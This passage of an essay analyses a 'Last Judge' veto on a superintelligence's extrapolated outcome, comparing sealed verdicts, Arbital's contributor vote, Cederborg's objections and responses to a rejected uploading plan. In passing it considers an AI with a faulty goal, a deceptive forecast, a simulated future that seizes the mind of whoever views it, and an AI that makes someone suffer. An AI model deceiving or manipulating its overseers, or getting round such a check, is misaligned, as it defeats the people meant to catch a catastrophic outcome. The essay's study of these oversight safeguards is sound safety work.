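Yudkowsky uses a less comfortable example, in which members of al-Qaeda are programming a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid ruining the future. He asks what advice he would give them, and then follows it himself. If they needed a Last Judge, he would tell them to surround the judge with safeguards. He would rather they went on imagining the triumph of Islam than learned that everyone ends up an atheist, because that discovery might lead them to meddle. They would see their meddling as a rescue, as the Greeks would, so builders who feel sure they are preventing a disaster cannot take that feeling as proof that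 they are.

Katja Grace thinks this temptation matters far less than catastrophe. If there is a substantial chance that an AI will destroy the world, she argues, nobody should give up an effective check just because the project's sponsors might see the plan and demand a larger share. She adds that if people need to be ignorant of how they will fare, the builders could replace some of that ignorance with randomness, for example by drawing lots for the shares after the judge has seen the forecast.

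Whether she is right depends on what the tempted people would do. For the judge in the example, with L = 3, launching without a check is worth 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 on average, and launching with the veto is worth 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36. If the sponsors always took a fifth of the value of every good outcome the judge approved, launching with the veto would still be worth about 0.26, which is more than 0.20, so it would be better to look.

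But if looking could lead somebody to seize control and cause a disaster worth −3, the builders should look only if the chance of this is below about 5%. Grace's reply works well against greedy sponsors, but less well against people who would impose their own idea of a good future on everyone forever.

### A sealed verdict, a vote of idealized contributors, or no check

Arbital suggests a way to keep the safety of looking at the outcome while removing most of the temptation. One volunteer gives a one-bit verdict, like the Last Judge, and if the verdict is no, the programmers learn nothing else. Arbital's example of how to ensure this is to put the volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no.

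The builders would then never learn what the outcome was, so they could not override it out of dislike, but they also could not find out what was wrong with it. In the example, two-thirds of the noes are false alarms, and after a sealed no, nobody could ask the judge what had caused the horror. The explosives also give the judge a strong personal reason to say yes. It would be better to promise the judge a comfortable life in isolation after a no, though a living judge might eventually talk. Arbital also warns that the simulated future might contain something that takes over the mind of whoever looks at it. A sealed room would stop this from spreading, but a judge whose mind had been taken over could still say yes.

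Arbital's three-stage scheme avoids having an actual person look at the outcome. It is meant for the case where most of humanity remains selfish even after extrapolation.

1. The AI extrapolates everyone's volition. It removes any concern people have about being checked, so that the check does not affect what they propose.
2. It extrapolates the volition of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution. These idealized contributors vote yes or no on the first result but cannot amend it. If they vote yes, the AI carries it out.
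3. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this too, and a second no shuts the AI down.

The contributors have to decide whether the result is too horrible to allow. They may not reject it in the hope of something better at the next stage, so the AI removes such strategic considerations from their extrapolation. Arbital defends the third stage as poetic justice, because people who think it acceptable to disregard others cannot consistently complain when the builders disregard them too.

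This check would probably raise few false alarms, since idealized contributors would not reject an outcome merely because it was unfamiliar. But they come from the same extrapolation procedure as the outcome and may share its faults. Of the 20 bad outcomes in the example, suppose that 15 come from a fault in that procedure and five from a selfish majority. If the contributors reject all five selfish outcomes, none of the other 15, and 5% of the good outcomes, then 15 of the 91 outcomes they approve are bad, or about 16%. The vote is still worth having whenever L exceeds 0.8, because it rejects so few good outcomes. But the contributors' yes leaves twice as much risk of a bad outcome as the actual judge's yes.

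The scheme also gives the people who built or paid for the AI a power nobody else has. Yudkowsky is wary of this in his original paper, where he says that anyone who tampers with CEV just to make it come out "right" may as well abandon it. Leaving out the selfish parts seems close to such tampering. But one commenter on Arbital's page points out that giving everyone equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who might then fight the project. Giving contributors a veto might make some of them more willing to cooperate.

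The last option is to have no check on the outcome. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) comes close to this, arguing that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. Having no check would avoid every false alarm and allow moral progress that a horrified judge would stop.

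But the handover is supposed to happen only once the AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested, and someone has to decide when they are. With L at 10, launching without a check is better than using the judge in the example only if the chance of a bad outcome is below about 5%. The tests would have to show that the chance is that low, so people would need to be competent to judge the tests instead of the outcome.

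### Why the builders still have to choose the right target

In *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI*, Cederborg argues against the view that a veto makes it less urgent to work out what an AI should aim at because the judge will stop a bad aim before it does any harm. His judge is an extrapolated person with an off switch, while Yudkowsky's Last Judge is an actual person looking at a forecast, so some of his objections do not apply to Yudkowsky's proposal. These include the objections about the faulty version of Steve who lets the launch go ahead and about Dave, who approves of any procedure that produces him.

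His other objections apply to both kinds of judge. The veto may fail because it rests on a mistaken assumption that nobody has examined. Reckless people may remove it because they are convinced that their aim is obviously correct. Sensible people may also disable it if, after several noes, they suspect that it is broken and fear that a rival is about to launch something far worse.

An actual judge who raises many false alarms would make this more likely, because the builders would know that any single no was probably mistaken. They could guard against it by asking several judges about the same outcome. If the judges' errors are independent, the chance that the outcome is bad is 33% after one no, 50% after two and 67% after three.

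In *A short summary of what I have been posting about*, Cederborg says that people could still have many reasons to launch quickly even if a limited AI prevented all unauthorized AI projects forever. Builders who accept Bostrom's comparison with surgery, for example, would want to hurry because people are dying.

A veto can also make things worse by preventing ordinary failures. Cederborg compares it to brakes, which let a driver avoid crashes and so reach a place where something far worse happens. His example is Bill, who has no special connection with the judge. If the AI's aim gives Bill no say over which wishes about him it adopts, the AI may end up trying to hurt him. A technical failure might only have killed Bill, but if the veto prevents that failure, the working AI could use enormous resources to make him suffer.

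Arbital records an error of this kind in a proposal for combining people's wishes. Bostrom suggested a negotiation in which, if the parties fail to agree, each has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Cederborg noticed that this gives enormous power to anyone who really wants others to suffer. Suppose 1% of people want this, and the hell they would create is 100 times as bad for everyone else as a heaven would be good. For the other 99%, this lottery is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would rather accept a future worth nothing to them, so the 1% can demand everything.

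Yudkowsky agreed, and added that anyone who could not reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. An actual judge who saw the resulting future would very likely reject it. But the agreement might have produced a future that was only empty or unfair, which a judge could easily approve, so somebody had to find the fault by studying the target itself.

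*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* proposes ruling out some outcomes beforehand, with a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even extrapolated wishes could not override. This protection would work even if nobody noticed a deception in a forecast. But an AI could meet all of these requirements and still openly do something terrible, so the floor would not replace the judge either.

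### What to do after a no

The safest response to a no is usually to stop. The builders do not need to know the judge's reasons, and Yudkowsky says that the programmers may always halt the work or hold a vote on dissolving the AI. But they must be able to shut the AI down, and the downside of stopping depends on what happens next. If a careless rival launches its own AI a month later, stopping may not have saved anyone.

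To revise the outcome, the builders need to know what was wrong, but they can't learn this from a sealed verdict. As a compromise, the judge could choose one of four reasons the builders had listed beforehand, such as "people are suffering" or "the forecast contradicts itself". This would give the builders at most two bits of information about the fault, which is enough to start looking for it but not enough to easily redesign the future to suit themselves.

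Another response is to wait until people are competent to decide by a direct vote. Yudkowsky expects CEV to lead to this by itself. The extrapolation already gives some weight to a person's present decision, but the AI may override it if the person's future self would be horrified. As people learn more and become wiser, their decisions should come to match their extrapolated wishes, and their votes could then settle what happens. Meanwhile, CEV would give humanity "emergency first aid" and time to grow up.

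But this growth happens while CEV is running. After a no, the builders would have no approved AI to provide the breathing space, so people would have to become wiser by ordinary means. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's proposal for a "Long Reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and then takes its time deciding what it wants. *Why viatopia is important* describes a more gradual version, in which people keep extending a global constitutional convention as they discover more questions to consider. Either could last for generations, and somebody would have to stop anyone from launching an AI in the meantime.

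It would also be hard to tell when the voters were ready. A match between their votes and the extrapolation could mean that they had grown wise, or that the extrapolation only reflected their present opinions.

Finally, the builders could carry out only the reversible parts of the outcome. Forethought's *Better Futures* similarly includes explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep humanity's options open. But a judge who could accept or reject each of ten parts separately would be choosing among 1,024 combinations, and would have ten bits of influence instead of one. To prevent this, the builders should decide what counts as reversible before anybody looks at the outcome.

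They should also use a different AI. If the judge said no because the first AI's goal was faulty, it would be dangerous to let that AI do anything, including things that people could supposedly undo. And a change that people can reverse may alter them so that they no longer want to reverse it.

### After a no to compulsory uploading

Suppose the judge rejects compulsory uploading because everyone might die. The forecast looks the same whether or not uploads are conscious, so the judge would reject it equally often in both cases, and the verdict gives the builders no evidence about whether uploads are conscious. If they think uploads are as likely to be conscious as not, launching makes sense only when L is less than 1 + 2c, which they could have worked out without a judge.

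If they stop, everyone keeps their body and goes on ageing, and about 60 million people die each year. If uploading would have worked, most of those people could have been saved. Bostrom's surgery analogy is most persuasive for someone who is about to die anyway. Even an uncertain upload may be a good bet for that person, though it is a much worse one for a healthy child.

The obvious revision is to make uploading voluntary. That would answer the objection to compulsion, and if uploads feel nothing, the people who refused would still be alive. But the builders should first find out why the idealized selves wanted to compel anyone. If the reason is a disease that will soon kill everyone who hasn't uploaded, removing the compulsion could be fatal for those who refuse. If nobody can give a comprehensible reason, the builders risk little by removing it, though doing so would still use up one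 of their few retries.

Delay would give researchers time to study consciousness, but they might never settle the question. Waiting would do much less harm if a separate, limited AI could first cure diseases and stop ageing. People who kept healthy bodies could still be uploaded later, whereas an uploaded person might be unable to return to a body. Lowering c also makes the veto more valuable, because fewer people would die while a false alarm postponed uploading.

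People with several more centuries to live could study the question much longer than any judge, and then vote. Even if 90% voted to upload everyone, the other 10% would not have consented, and the vote would not show that uploads are conscious.
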